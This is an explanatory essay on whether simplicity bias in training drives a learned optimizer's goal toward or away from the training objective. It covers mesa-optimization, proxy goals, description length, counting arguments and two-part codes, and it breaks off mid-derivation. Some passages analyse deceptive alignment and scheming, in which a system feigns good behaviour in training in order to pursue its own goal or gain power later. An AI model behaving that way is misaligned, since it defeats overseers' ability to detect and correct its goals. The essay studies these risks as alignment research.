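# Does simplicity pressure in machine learning push learned objectives toward the training objective or away from it?

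## Base objectives, learned objectives and what "simple" can mean

In machine learning, engineers choose a function that scores behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) until the behaviour scores well. Many different parameter settings usually score about equally well, and training tends to land on the simpler ones. If the finished system has a goal of its own, this tendency could bring that goal closer to the function the engineers chose or move it further away. AI safety researchers have argued for both possibilities since 2019.

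Evan Hubinger, one of those researchers, gave a simple example in an interview on the podcast AXRP. An engineer trains a model on small mazes, rewards it for reaching the end, and puts a green arrow at the end of each maze. Later the model meets larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. It may navigate them badly, which would be an ordinary failure, or it may navigate them well but go to the arrow instead of the end. During training, a model heading for the end would make the same moves as one heading for the arrow, so the engineer could not tell from the scores which one she had.

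### The two objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed most of the vocabulary for such cases. The *base objective* is the function by which the training process scores a system: a loss, a reward or, if one treats evolution as a training process, roughly reproductive fitness. An *optimizer*, in their sense, is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective which it represents explicitly. When training turns out a system of that kind, the system is a *learned optimizer* and the objective inside it is the *learned objective*. (The paper's own words are mesa-optimizer and mesa-objective. "Mesa" is there as the opposite of "meta", because the learned optimizer sits one level below the training process.)

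Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it. Someone optimized a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself does no search. Image classifiers are mostly like the cap. Training reduces their error rate, but they run no search of their own. Humans are the usual example of a learned optimizer. Evolution selected human brains for fitness, but those brains plan for food, company and other goals, and some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy but warn that it won't hold up under close scrutiny.

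Their working example is a cleaning robot whose base objective rewards a clean floor. Training might produce a robot whose learned objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. This robot scores well in training because sweeping makes floors clean, but if it is deployed where it can scatter the dust back onto the floor, it does so in order to sweep again. Another robot might have the learned objective of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor in training because that is where dust is easiest to get, but in a house with a potted plant, it would vacuum up the soil in the pot because that is easier to get.

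Sweeps and collected dust are *proxies*, quantities that correlate with the base objective in training but may not elsewhere. A proxy can be a cause or an effect: sweeping causes clean floors, while dust in the vacuum cleaner results from cleaning them. Both connections hold only as long as the surroundings resemble the *training distribution*, the range of situations (with their frequencies) from which the training examples come.

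A robot that scores well on the base objective in training while pursuing something else is *pseudo-aligned*, while one that pursues clean floors in both old and new houses is *robustly aligned*. Proxies are the most common route to pseudo-alignment in this literature, but not the only one. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which cleans diligently because it wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up ceases to exist. This robot behaves well because of its mistake, and it stops cleaning when it learns that the dirt still exists.

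### What the training score depends on

Two lines summarise how the objectives relate, on the assumption that the learned optimizer finds the best policy for its own goal:

```
θ*   =  argmax over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
π_θ  =  argmax over π of  E[ O_learned(π | θ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy (a rule that takes situations to actions), E for an expected value, and O_base and O_learned for the base and learned objectives. The lower line describes a system with parameters θ, which contains some learned objective and follows the policy π_θ that scores best on it. The upper line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. O_learned doesn't appear in the upper line and affects the score only through the behaviour it produces, so two learned objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data get the same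 score, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues give an especially clear example of how selection on behaviour can fail to separate two goals. A button turns on a lamp after a ten-second delay, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the base objective rewards a lit lamp. A system whose goal is the light and a system whose goal is pressing the button will both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes ten seconds after the press, so anyone who looked at the timing could work out that it is for the lit lamp. The environment therefore contains the information needed to separate the two goals, but selection on behaviour doesn't use it.

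(Some selection on internals does happen in practice. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, known as weight regularization. But this is a very coarse instrument, and nothing in it picks out the part of a network that holds a goal, if there is such a part.)

When several goals would earn the same score, something other than the score has to settle which of them the system ends up with. The general name for this is *inductive bias*: whatever decides which of several solutions that fit the training data a learning method will find. *Simplicity pressure* is the inductive bias at issue here, and it covers any feature of training that favours simpler solutions among those that score equally well. One way to picture it is as an extra term in the upper line:

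```
θ*   =  argmax over θ of  ( E[ O_base(π_θ) ]  −  λ · C(θ) )
```

C(θ) is the complexity of the system with parameters θ, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Real training seldom computes such a term explicitly, and how far it behaves as if it did is an empirical question. The term is still useful because it shows that a learned objective can matter through the complexity it adds as well as through the behaviour it produces. Training can therefore favour one goal over another even when both produce identical behaviour in training. Which goal it favours depends on what C measures, and people in this debate use "simple" in at least two senses.

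### Description length

The *description length* of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write the thing down in a given language. The shortest possible description has a standard mathematical form, Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, define it by treating any computable function A from bit strings to bit strings as a programming language. (The function may be undefined on some inputs, as some programs never halt.) A program p is a string of bits, |p| is its length, and A(p) is what comes out when one runs it. The complexity of a string x in the language A is then

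```
K_A(x)  =  min { |p| : A(p) = x }
```

which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print zero a million times" is a short instruction. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is nothing to do but list them. Coin-flip strings are the normal case. By a counting argument in Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, more than three quarters of all strings of a given length have no program that is more than two bits shorter than the string itself.

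The definition depends on the language A, which looks like a serious defect. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Some languages are universal, meaning that they can run the programs of any other language once they have an interpreter for it. Take a universal language U, any other language A, and the shortest A-program for x. Put an interpreter for A, written in U, in front of that program. The result is a U-program for x, so

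```
K_U(x)  ≤  K_A(x) + c
```

where c is the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same whatever x is, so c doesn't depend on x. If both languages are universal the argument runs in both directions, and the two complexities of any string differ by at most a constant.

Kolmogorov, whom Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, expected the constant for reasonable languages to be "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which is small enough that one can speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* without naming a language. An interpreter for BLC, a minimal language implemented by an entry in the IOCCC (a contest for deliberately obscure C code), takes 232 bits when written in BLC itself. Interpreters for bigger languages will take more.

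A few hundred bits are negligible next to the length of a novel, but a goal may be a very short string. Suppose, for illustration, that "reach the end of the maze" takes 60 bits in one language and "reach the green arrow" takes 40, so the arrow is the simpler goal by 20 bits. In another language, whose complexities differ from these by at most c, the arrow's complexity could be higher by c and the end's lower by c. The theorem therefore guarantees that the arrow stays simpler only if the original gap was larger than 2c. If c is 232 bits, the gap must exceed 464 bits, so a gap of 20 doesn't guarantee that the arrow stays simpler.

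People who study the complexity of short strings know this difficulty well. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which greatly affects the complexity of short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) constructs such a machine by making one change to an existing universal machine. When the altered machine receives a certain very short program, it runs the long program for the chosen string instead. The machine is still universal and the theorem still holds, but the chosen string is now simple.

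Nobody would adopt a language like that in good faith, but switching between two sensible languages can easily change the length of a goal's description by more than the difference between two short goals. In a neural network, the architecture and the concepts the network has already formed act as the language, so anyone who calls one goal simpler than another has to say in which language.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every string. Bédard gives the proof. Suppose a program M could compute it. Another program could then go through all strings in order, use M to check each one, and print the first whose complexity exceeds B. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, this program needs to contain only the number B, which takes about 2 log B bits. For a large enough B, the whole program is therefore shorter than B bits, yet it prints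 a string that no program of B bits or fewer can print. A training process that selects the shortest program in the strict sense is therefore an idealisation, and actual training can at most favour systems that are short by some cruder standard.

### Running time

The other meaning of "simple" is "quick to run". The *time complexity* of a system is the number of computing steps it takes to produce its output. This has little to do with the length of the system's description, since a three-line program can run for a century.

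A related measure uses Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of elementary gates (AND, OR, NOT) that takes a fixed number of input bits and contains no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to an output. Because there are no loops, an instruction that a program states once and repeats a million times needs a million copies in the circuit. Size therefore tracks the total amount of work, and depth tracks how long the work takes if all gates that can operate at the same time do so. (There are also measures that combine length with time, such as one due to Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.)

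Length and running time can rank programs in opposite orders, most clearly when a lookup table is compared with a search procedure. For a task with thirty yes-or-no inputs, a table that stores the right answer for every case has 2^30 rows, a little over a billion, but finding the right row takes only thirty steps, one for each input. A search procedure for the same task might fit on half a page, because it only describes what a good answer looks like and how to generate candidates, but it has to generate and test those candidates every time it is used. A penalty on length therefore favours the search procedure, while a penalty on steps favours the table. A penalty on circuit depth also favours the table, since its circuit can be quite shallow. A penalty on circuit size is less favourable to it, because the circuit may need a number of gates on the order of the number of rows.

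### The goal and the rest of the system

A learned optimizer contains a goal, some machinery for searching, and usually a *world model*, which represents how its surroundings work. Any pressure on complexity applies to all of these together, and a simpler goal does not always make for a simpler system.

For description length there is an exact rule that connects them. Write K(y|x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it has x to hand. The chain rule, in the form that Bédard gives for programs that mark their own end, is

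```
K(x, y)  =  K(x) + K(y | x*)  +  a constant
```

where x* is the shortest program for x. Let x be the world model together with the search machinery, and let y be the goal. The cost of the whole is then the cost of the machinery plus whatever it takes to specify the goal to a system that already has the machinery. This second quantity is the one that matters when two candidate systems share everything but their goals, and it can be far smaller than the length of the goal on its own. "Win at chess" takes a good deal of explaining to someone who has never seen a board, and three words to someone who plays.

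If the candidates differ in more than their goals, the first term matters too. A system with a shorter goal may not be simpler overall if it needs a larger world model or more complex planning to score well with that goal.

Running time has no such tidy rule, but the same caution applies. A goal can have a short description and still take a lot of computation to pursue, or the reverse. Checkmate, for example, is easy to define and recognise, but pursuing it well takes an immense amount of computation.

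### Favouring an optimizer and favouring a goal

Simplicity pressure can affect whether training produces a learned optimizer and, if it does, which goal that optimizer has. An example from the 2019 paper concerns only the first effect. Suppose the task is always to output a path through the same maze. A system could store the list of turns, or it could contain a general path-finding procedure that reads the maze as input and works out the turns each time.

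Suppose the route passes 5,000 forks with two ways on at each, so the list takes 5,000 bits, while a general path-finder takes 1,000. The path-finder is 4,000 bits shorter, and it would still take 1,000 bits if the maze were ten times as long. For a maze with 500 forks the list is shorter, so the effect needs a task of some complexity. Training that selects strongly for short descriptions may therefore produce a system that can solve any maze, although it was trained on only one. Hubinger and colleagues conclude more generally that an optimizer is a compressed version of the behaviour it produces. Compression needs some structure to exploit, so, as they note, it would not help a classifier for random noise.

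Variety in the task gives a further reason to expect optimizers, and they sketch it with a toy model. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It costs f(x) bits to build a system that can itself do x bits of search when it runs. Training has to spread what remains over all N situations, while the system can turn its own search entirely on the situation in front of it. So each situation receives

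```
(P − f(x)) / N  +  x
```

bits in total. One more bit of search at run time adds one bit to this sum and takes away f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the cost of building that extra bit of ability. The trade is worth making as long as f′(x) is less than N. In a more varied environment, then, it pays to build a system that searches more. The authors say themselves that the model rests on questionable simplifications. One of them, that building a good searcher costs about the same whatever the environment, drew an objection in the comments beneath the forum version by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, because problems that are hard in general often become easy for a searcher that has the right knowledge built in.

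A penalty on running time discourages learned optimizers, because search at run time takes a lot of computation. Training will tend instead to do the work in advance and store the results as heuristics, much as the lookup table does. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising description length favours learned optimizers and that penalising time disfavours them. They also offer what they call a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a learned optimizer.

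None of this determines which goal the optimizer will have. Suppose there is a green arrow at the end of the path-finder's maze. The program must test whether it has arrived, and it could check for either the end of the maze or the arrow. Everything else in the program can stay the same. Both versions save the full 4,000 bits, because that saving comes from having a path-finder at all. The two tests may differ in length by a few bits, and which one is shorter depends on the language.

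The two effects may even pull apart. When evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues posted *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), the forum version of the paper's section on goals ("evhub" is Hubinger), the researcher Rohin Shah suggested a general pattern in a comment. A property of training that favours heuristics and proxies will make optimizers less likely, and it will also make it more likely that an optimizer, if one does arise, pursues a proxy. In symbols:

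```
P(optimizer with a proxy goal)  =  P(optimizer) × P(proxy goal | optimizer)
```

The same change to training can lower the first factor and raise the second. Hubinger agreed with this in general but didn't think it always held. For instance, he thought both factors might improve if engineers wrote the search procedure themselves and left only the objective to training. Shah had listed simplicity bias among his examples, along with penalties on time, and much of the later dispute was about whether it belongs on that list.

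It is far from settled whether training produces learned optimizers in the paper's sense. One commenter beneath the forum version by Hubinger and colleagues thought that a large enough set of learned heuristics could play chess well without any search. Someone replied with the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a tree search written by its engineers, and estimated from memory that without the search it plays at roughly International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman. Somebody else made up a game that seems to defeat heuristics. Players take turns adding a letter to a string, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn, and the first bit of the final string decides the winner. The first commenter conceded this case and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he admitted he couldn't yet define.

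The same commenter had a more basic worry, that a capable system might not divide into a goal and the abilities that serve it. Humans don't seem to divide this way. Someone who sets out to raise a family may later decide to devote her life to public service, and it's hard to name one fixed objective she was optimizing all along. If trained systems are like this, the phrase "learned objective" may not refer to anything definite in them.

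The dispute over goals starts from the assumption that training has produced a learned optimizer with a learned objective, so from here on we set these doubts aside. The second factor in the product above is still open. One view is that the simplest goal that scores well in training is usually some proxy, so simplicity pressure leads away from the base objective. The other is that once training is varied enough to expose the proxies, the base objective is the simplest goal that still scores well, so the same pressure leads towards it.

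## The argument that the simplest learned objective is usually a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues argued for the first of these views in a short passage on what they called compression of the mesa-optimizer. There are more pseudo-aligned objectives than robustly aligned ones, they reasoned, so there is more room among them for an especially simple one. They expected that in most cases several pseudo-aligned optimizers would be simpler than any robustly aligned one. As a list of premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

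1. Many objectives would lead a capable system to score well on the training data.
2. Few of those objectives match the base objective outside the training data.
3. The larger a set of objectives is, the better the chance that it contains one with a very short description.
4. Among systems that score well, training favours the one with the shortest description.
5. So training will usually favour a system whose objective is a proxy.

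### Goals that the data cannot tell apart

The first two premises rest on what the paper calls *unidentifiability*, meaning that training data often contain too little information to single out one concept. Each objective that the data can't distinguish from the base objective adds a way to be pseudo-aligned, so most optimizers that score well will be pseudo-aligned. Hubinger and colleagues consider unidentifiability critical because it makes every other source of pseudo-alignment worse.

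The mazes with a green arrow at the end contain no information that would tell the possible objectives apart. The ten-second delay in the button and lamp example does provide that information, but selection on behaviour doesn't use it. A system could also pursue the click of the switch or the current in the wire, since both always accompany a lit lamp in training.

Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty about natural selection. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so selection can't favor either. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that frogs don't have goals that precise. On their view, evolution and machine learning only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A commenter on their essay answered that selection only tests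 behavior in the situations where it took place. Another pointed to humans, whose fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in Korea and 1.0 in China. The commenters seem right, because a frog that snaps at dots will behave differently from one that snaps at flies in a room full of black beads, even if there is no fact about what the frog is really after.

So the first premise seems to hold for most realistic training data. Whether the second holds depends on how closely a learned objective has to match the base objective. Only one function matches it exactly, but many others may agree with it in every situation that matters.

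### Only the shorter rivals matter

The third premise is shakier because the lengths of objectives aren't assigned at random. Any goal that fits the data has endless variants with an exception added, such as "reach the end of the maze, unless it has exactly 7,313 walls". These variants increase the number of proxies without making the shortest proxy any shorter. If lengths were random, the premise would clearly hold, because the base objective would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the shortest of 1,000 objectives that fit the data.

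A proxy is simpler than the base objective only if its description is shorter. There are 2^L − 1 strings of fewer than L bits, so a 20-bit base objective has at most about a million shorter alternatives, while a 400-bit one has up to about 10^120. Most of these strings describe no goal, or a goal that would score badly, but one that scores well is enough for the argument. The premise is therefore much more plausible for a complicated base objective than for a simple one.

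One co-author defended the argument in the comments on the paper's forum version. Training tests a system on finitely many situations, and the learned objective can be anything outside them. Simplicity pressure would produce exactly the base objective only if that objective were the single simplest one that fits all the data. The co-author thought this unlikely even for very large training sets, because so many objectives are possible, but conceded that training might get pretty close.

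The author also claimed more broadly that selecting for anything other than similarity to the base objective will tend to produce a different objective, because among so many objectives there is probably one that gains more from being simple than it loses by being further from the base objective. This claim includes proxies that score slightly worse in training. With a complexity term λ · C(θ) in the training formula, a proxy wins whenever λ times the bits it saves is more than the score it gives up. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.0005 per bit, a proxy that is 100 bits shorter can score 0.04 lower and still win.

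This broader claim has little to do with simplicity. It would apply to a preference for any trait that varies among objectives, and it works only if the trait is a poor guide to how close an objective is to the base objective. If the shorter objectives among those that score well tend to be closer to the base objective, a preference for them could bring training closer to it overall, even if training seldom produced it exactly. The commenter the author was answering had offered a reason to think shorter objectives do tend to be closer.

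### A patchwork of proxies

A proxy that works in one kind of situation often fails in another, so a system in a varied environment will probably need several. The commenter pointed out that several proxies take longer to describe, because the description has to specify each one and how to trade them off against each other. The commenter thought it was rarer for a single proxy to track a complex base objective across a wide range of environments.

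If every house the cleaning robot trains in has bare, dusty floors, collecting dust is enough to score well. Once some houses also have spilled milk, muddy boots and toys lying about, a robot that only collects dust will score badly. It needs further goals for liquids, mud and clutter, and a rule for which to deal with first. A robot that pursues clean floors can work out these goals and the rule for itself.

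Suppose the base objective takes 400 bits and each proxy takes 40. A single proxy that does the job then wins by 360 bits. Ten proxies cost as much as the base objective, and eleven cost 440 bits, so a patchwork of more than ten is longer even before it contains any trade-offs. If each proxy after the first also needs a 10-bit weight, which allows 1,024 levels of importance relative to the first, the cost is

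```
length of a patchwork of k proxies  =  40k + 10(k − 1)  bits
```

That comes to 390 bits for eight proxies and 440 for nine, so the patchwork is no longer the simpler objective once it has nine or more proxies. If the right exchange rate has to be stated separately for every pair of proxies, six proxies take 390 bits and seven take 490.

These figures are invented, and different ones would move the break-even point. They also leave out any extra knowledge a system needs to pursue the base objective directly, and how much it needs depends on what it already knows. If that knowledge took 200 bits that the patchwork could do without, the patchwork with simple weights would remain shorter up to twelve proxies. Whatever the numbers, a patchwork grows with the number of situations that need their own proxy, while the base objective stays the same length. The commenter therefore thought that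 pressure towards short descriptions might make robust alignment easier, and that Shah's pattern might hold for simplicity after all, with strong simplicity pressure at the end favouring robustly aligned optimizers.

The objection works well against patchworks, but a proxy need not be a patchwork. Suppose that 60 of the 400 bits in the cleaning robot's base objective forbid damaging carpets, and that no training house has a carpet. Deleting that clause leaves a 340-bit goal that scores just as well in every training house. The calculation above does not apply to this goal, because it is not a collection of separate proxies. Length pressure would favour the 340-bit goal, and the robot might ruin the first carpet it encountered.

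Simplicity pressure therefore works against goals that add something to the base objective, such as the exception for mazes with 7,313 walls, but favours goals that leave out something training never tested. The commenter agreed that with modest amounts of data there would probably be a proxy simpler than the real goal, but based their argument on what happens as the data grow.

The patchwork objection also doesn't apply to another kind of goal. A system that understands it is in training and has a long-term goal, perhaps a very short and odd one, may do well on every training task because this helps it survive and pursue that goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. A commenter beneath Belrose and Pope's essay argued that for such a system every goal is compatible with all the problems solved in training, so one short goal can cover every environment, however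 varied. The same commenter thought the simple game-playing systems in the research literature were far from capable of this kind of scheming, and wasn't sure it was a good way to think about language models either. The argument also assumes that training has already produced a system capable of long-term deception, and that capability itself adds complexity.

### How directly training selects for length

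For the fourth premise, Hubinger and colleagues thought that almost every training process would show some bias towards simplicity, and they named three sources. Engineers may impose the bias explicitly, by penalising large parameters or making parts of a network share parameters. It may come from the architecture, since neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to the data even without a penalty. Limited size may also favour compressed solutions, because a model with a fixed capacity performs best when it wastes none of that capacity.

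None of these amounts to a search for the shortest program. Nearly all training methods change a system in small steps that each improve its score, so they can miss a good solution if everything around it performs badly. (The paper's word for how easily training can find a solution is *reachability*.) Proxies might therefore win without being shorter. A robot that pursues dust collection needs a model of how its actions affect the dust. A robot that collects dust to get clean floors also needs a model of how dust relates to cleanliness, which is of no use until the first model is in place. Hubinger and colleagues infer, informally, that systems might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the base objective. That would hold even if the base objective had the shortest description.

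*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a research outline on when training produces learned optimizers with unwanted goals, argues that even if Occam's razor holds and short hypotheses are generally good, this only supports the belief that one of the shortest is correct. The very shortest may not be the intended one. The outline adds that a relatively short piece of extra code may be enough to turn any hypothesis into one that behaves well for a time and then turns harmful. Good and bad hypotheses would then have similar lengths, so it would be hard to be confident that the bad ones are always longer.

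### What one should count

The step from "there are more of these" to "training will probably produce one of these" also appears in the debate about scheming. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training to gain power for its own ends. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting schemers. On this argument, a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer could have almost any goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

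Belrose and Pope attack this argument with a parody, which concludes that training should produce networks that memorise their training data. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, whereas one that memorises may do anything on new inputs, so there are "more" memorising functions. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right. The share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

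Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training score that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were usually close to those of good networks.

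Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability in the absence of a reason to favour some. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If one draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle and picks a random chord, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method of picking, which "random" doesn't specify. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

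Hubinger replied beneath the essay that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. He set readers an exercise about data points that lie on a line. Many different programs implement the line, he argued, including the shortest one padded with comments or other material that makes no difference. In his view, the argument that a learner should memorise the points instead is mistaken because it relies on there being only one way to implement the line, compared with many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

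Padding strongly favors functions that take few bits to specify. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long, the line takes 50 bits, and a table of the points takes 500. The line leaves 950 bits free, so 2^950 programs implement it. The table leaves 500 bits free, so only 2^500 programs use it, even if every setting of those bits gives a different way to behave on new inputs. Programs that implement the line outnumber them by a factor of 2^450.

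In the general version, a machine reads a program bit by bit, and each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A particular program of n bits then has probability 2^−n, so short programs get far more weight. This distribution, called the *universal prior*, gives equal probability to each bit value but not to each function. Another commenter concluded that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". If that's right, the addition example refutes only counting arguments that weight all functions equally. The 2019 argument uses description length from the start and doesn't weight them equally.

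In their second parody of simplicity arguments, Belrose and Pope reason that simplicity pressure should favour memorising over learning addition, because a network that memorises could give the same constant answer to every new input, and a constant is simpler than addition. This reasoning is flawed because the description must also cover the training data. Storing 992 sums at about 14.3 bits each takes more than 14,000 bits, even without recording which sum belongs to which problem, and a procedure for addition is far shorter. But this answer doesn't rule out a proxy like the green arrow. A system that heads for the arrow doesn't need to store any mazes, because its short goal produces the right moves in all of them. Of the proxies above, only the patchwork resembles a table of stored sums.

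Their other objection to simplicity arguments is harder to dismiss. If "simple" means short in a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes, then "simpler" just means "more likely". So we can't infer that training will favour a goal because it seems intuitively simple.

Weighting goals by length also changes what the third premise claims. If training strictly picks the shortest description, it never picks a longer goal, however many there are. If it behaves more like a draw in which a goal of n bits has weight 2^−n, large numbers of longer goals can add up, though their number must double to make up for each extra bit. The nine-proxy patchwork above takes 440 bits, so it has 2^40 (about a trillion) times less weight than the 400-bit base objective. But suppose training would accept any of 32 settings for each of the patchwork's eight weights. Then 32^8, or 2^40, patchworks fit the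 data, and together they weigh as much as the base objective. The single 340-bit goal without the carpet clause weighs 2^60 times as much as the base objective.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Hubinger said he used Kolmogorov complexity because it is a simple framework to reason about, and that he had no airtight argument about networks. He would be happy to count settings of a network's actual parameters, but he didn't think anyone understood that space well enough. One of his critics agreed. A defender of the essay objected that such a count would weight the settings by how likely engineers are to start training from them, and so would no longer rely on indifference, though this might be a dispute about words.

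A similar disagreement followed *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter argued that human-friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless somebody deliberately put specific information into that space. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counting is some evidence, but gave it less weight the further the counted space is from how engineers train these systems.

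## How more varied training data favours the base objective

The commenter who raised the patchwork objection asked what would happen if engineers kept choosing the simplest system that scores well while they added more and more data, until the data covered everything they cared about. Since each new kind of situation makes a patchwork of proxies longer, the commenter expected training to arrive eventually at an optimizer that pursues the base objective. (A preference for fast systems would not lead there, since it may well end in a lookup table that acts at random on new inputs.)

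If the data covered every situation that mattered, any system with a perfect score would behave well in all of them, simple or not. Simplicity matters while the data cover only some of those situations and the system has to generalize to the rest. So we need to know how much data it takes before the simplest system that fits is also a good one. The commenter suspected that this was the main point of disagreement, and asked whether the co-author thought the necessary amount was too large for anyone ever to reach.

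In reply, the co-author agreed that penalties on description length broadly help against pseudo-alignment and that penalties on computation make it more likely. One caveat was that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction based on the universal prior, still seemed unsafe to the co-author, even though it favours short descriptions as strongly as any method could. The co-author admitted that nobody could physically build it.

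The commenter also had a practical reason to keep favouring simplicity. Selecting directly for closeness to the base objective would be better, but the commenter could think of only two ways to do it: having engineers write the search procedure themselves or selecting on a system's internals.

### When a proxy stops being the shorter description

A *two-part code* lets us put numbers on the limiting argument. To describe the correct behaviour in N training examples, one first writes down a goal, and then writes down corrections for the examples in which a system with that goal acts wrongly. If the goal takes L bits and the corrections average d bits per example, then

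```
total length  =  L + N · d
```

A learner that minimises this total will put up with a proxy's mistakes for as long as they cost less than the bits the proxy saves. Suppose the base objective needs no corrections. The proxy then gives the shorter total while L_proxy + N · d is less than L_base, which is to say while

```
N  <  (L_base − L_proxy) / d
```

Suppose the base objective takes 400 bits to describe and a proxy takes 100. If the proxy needs 0.01 extra bits per example to account for the training data, its total description is shorter until there are 30,000 examples. If it needs 1 extra bit per example, its total is shorter only until there are 300. If the two objectives never call for different actions in training, the proxy needs no extra bits, and its total stays shorter however many examples there are.

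For yes-or-no decisions, 0.01 bits per example corresponds to a proxy that errs about once in 1,160 examples. Over 30,000 examples it makes about 26 mistakes, and recording each one takes between 11 and 12 bits, most of which identify the example. At 1 bit per example, the proxy is wrong half the time, which is no better than a coin flip.

The cleaning robot's 340-bit goal, which lacks the clause about carpets, has a d of zero as long as no training house has a carpet. Suppose instead that one house in 1,000 has a carpet, and count each house as a single yes-or-no decision. Then d is about 0.011, and simplicity pressure favours the full 400-bit objective after about 5,300 houses, of which only about five have carpets. The argument needs varied data and not just a lot of it, because adding houses of a new kind raises d, and raising N with more familiar houses has no effect while d is zero.

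With several proxies, the winner changes more than once. Here is an invented example:

| Goal | Length in bits | Extra cost per example | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude proxy | 100 | 1 | up to about 170 examples |
| Better proxy | 250 | 0.1 | from 170 to 1,000 |
| Close proxy | 340 | 0.01 | from 1,000 to 6,000 |
| Base objective | 400 | 0 | above 6,000 |

As training continues, the model's goals agree with the base objective more and more often, which fits the co-author's earlier concession that training might get pretty close. The last proxy to be eliminated is the one that errs least often, and it is also the hardest for an engineer to notice from the scores.

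Dividing the total by N gives the average correction per example plus L/N. This is equivalent to setting λ to 1/N in the training formula's complexity term, λ · C(θ), so the pressure towards simplicity fades as the data grow. But engineers might keep λ fixed instead. At the earlier figure of 0.0005 per bit, the 100-bit proxy gains an advantage of 0.15 per example, which outweighs an extra correction of 0.01 per example however large N is. More examples of the same kind would then never dislodge the proxy. Dislodging it would take data on which it fails often enough to push d above 0.15.

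### Many rivals, fewer examples

Hubinger and colleagues suggested raising d through *adversarial training*, in which a person or a program looks for situations where the system does badly and trains it on those. The environments would be sampled adversarially from a very wide distribution. For this to work, every objective that training can reach more easily than the base objective must lead to different behaviour in some situation, and training must reward the behaviour that fits the base objective there. They thought this would probably be very difficult, though not impossible, for complicated base objectives. If training reaches shorter objectives more easily, the number of possible shorter objectives doubles with every bit of the base objective's length, so distinguishing it from all of them gets exponentially harder.

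The number of rivals does grow that fast. But a single example can rule out a great many of them at once, and a standard result in learning theory, the *Occam bound*, gives the number of examples that is enough when they are random draws from the training distribution. Call a goal bad if a system pursuing it acts wrongly in more than a share ε of the situations in that distribution. A bad goal survives one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and it survives m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Fewer than 2^L goals are shorter than L bits. The chance that any bad goal among them survives all m examples is therefore below 2^L · e^(−εm). Set this equal to a small probability δ, solve for m, and the result is

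```
m  =  ( L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / ε
```

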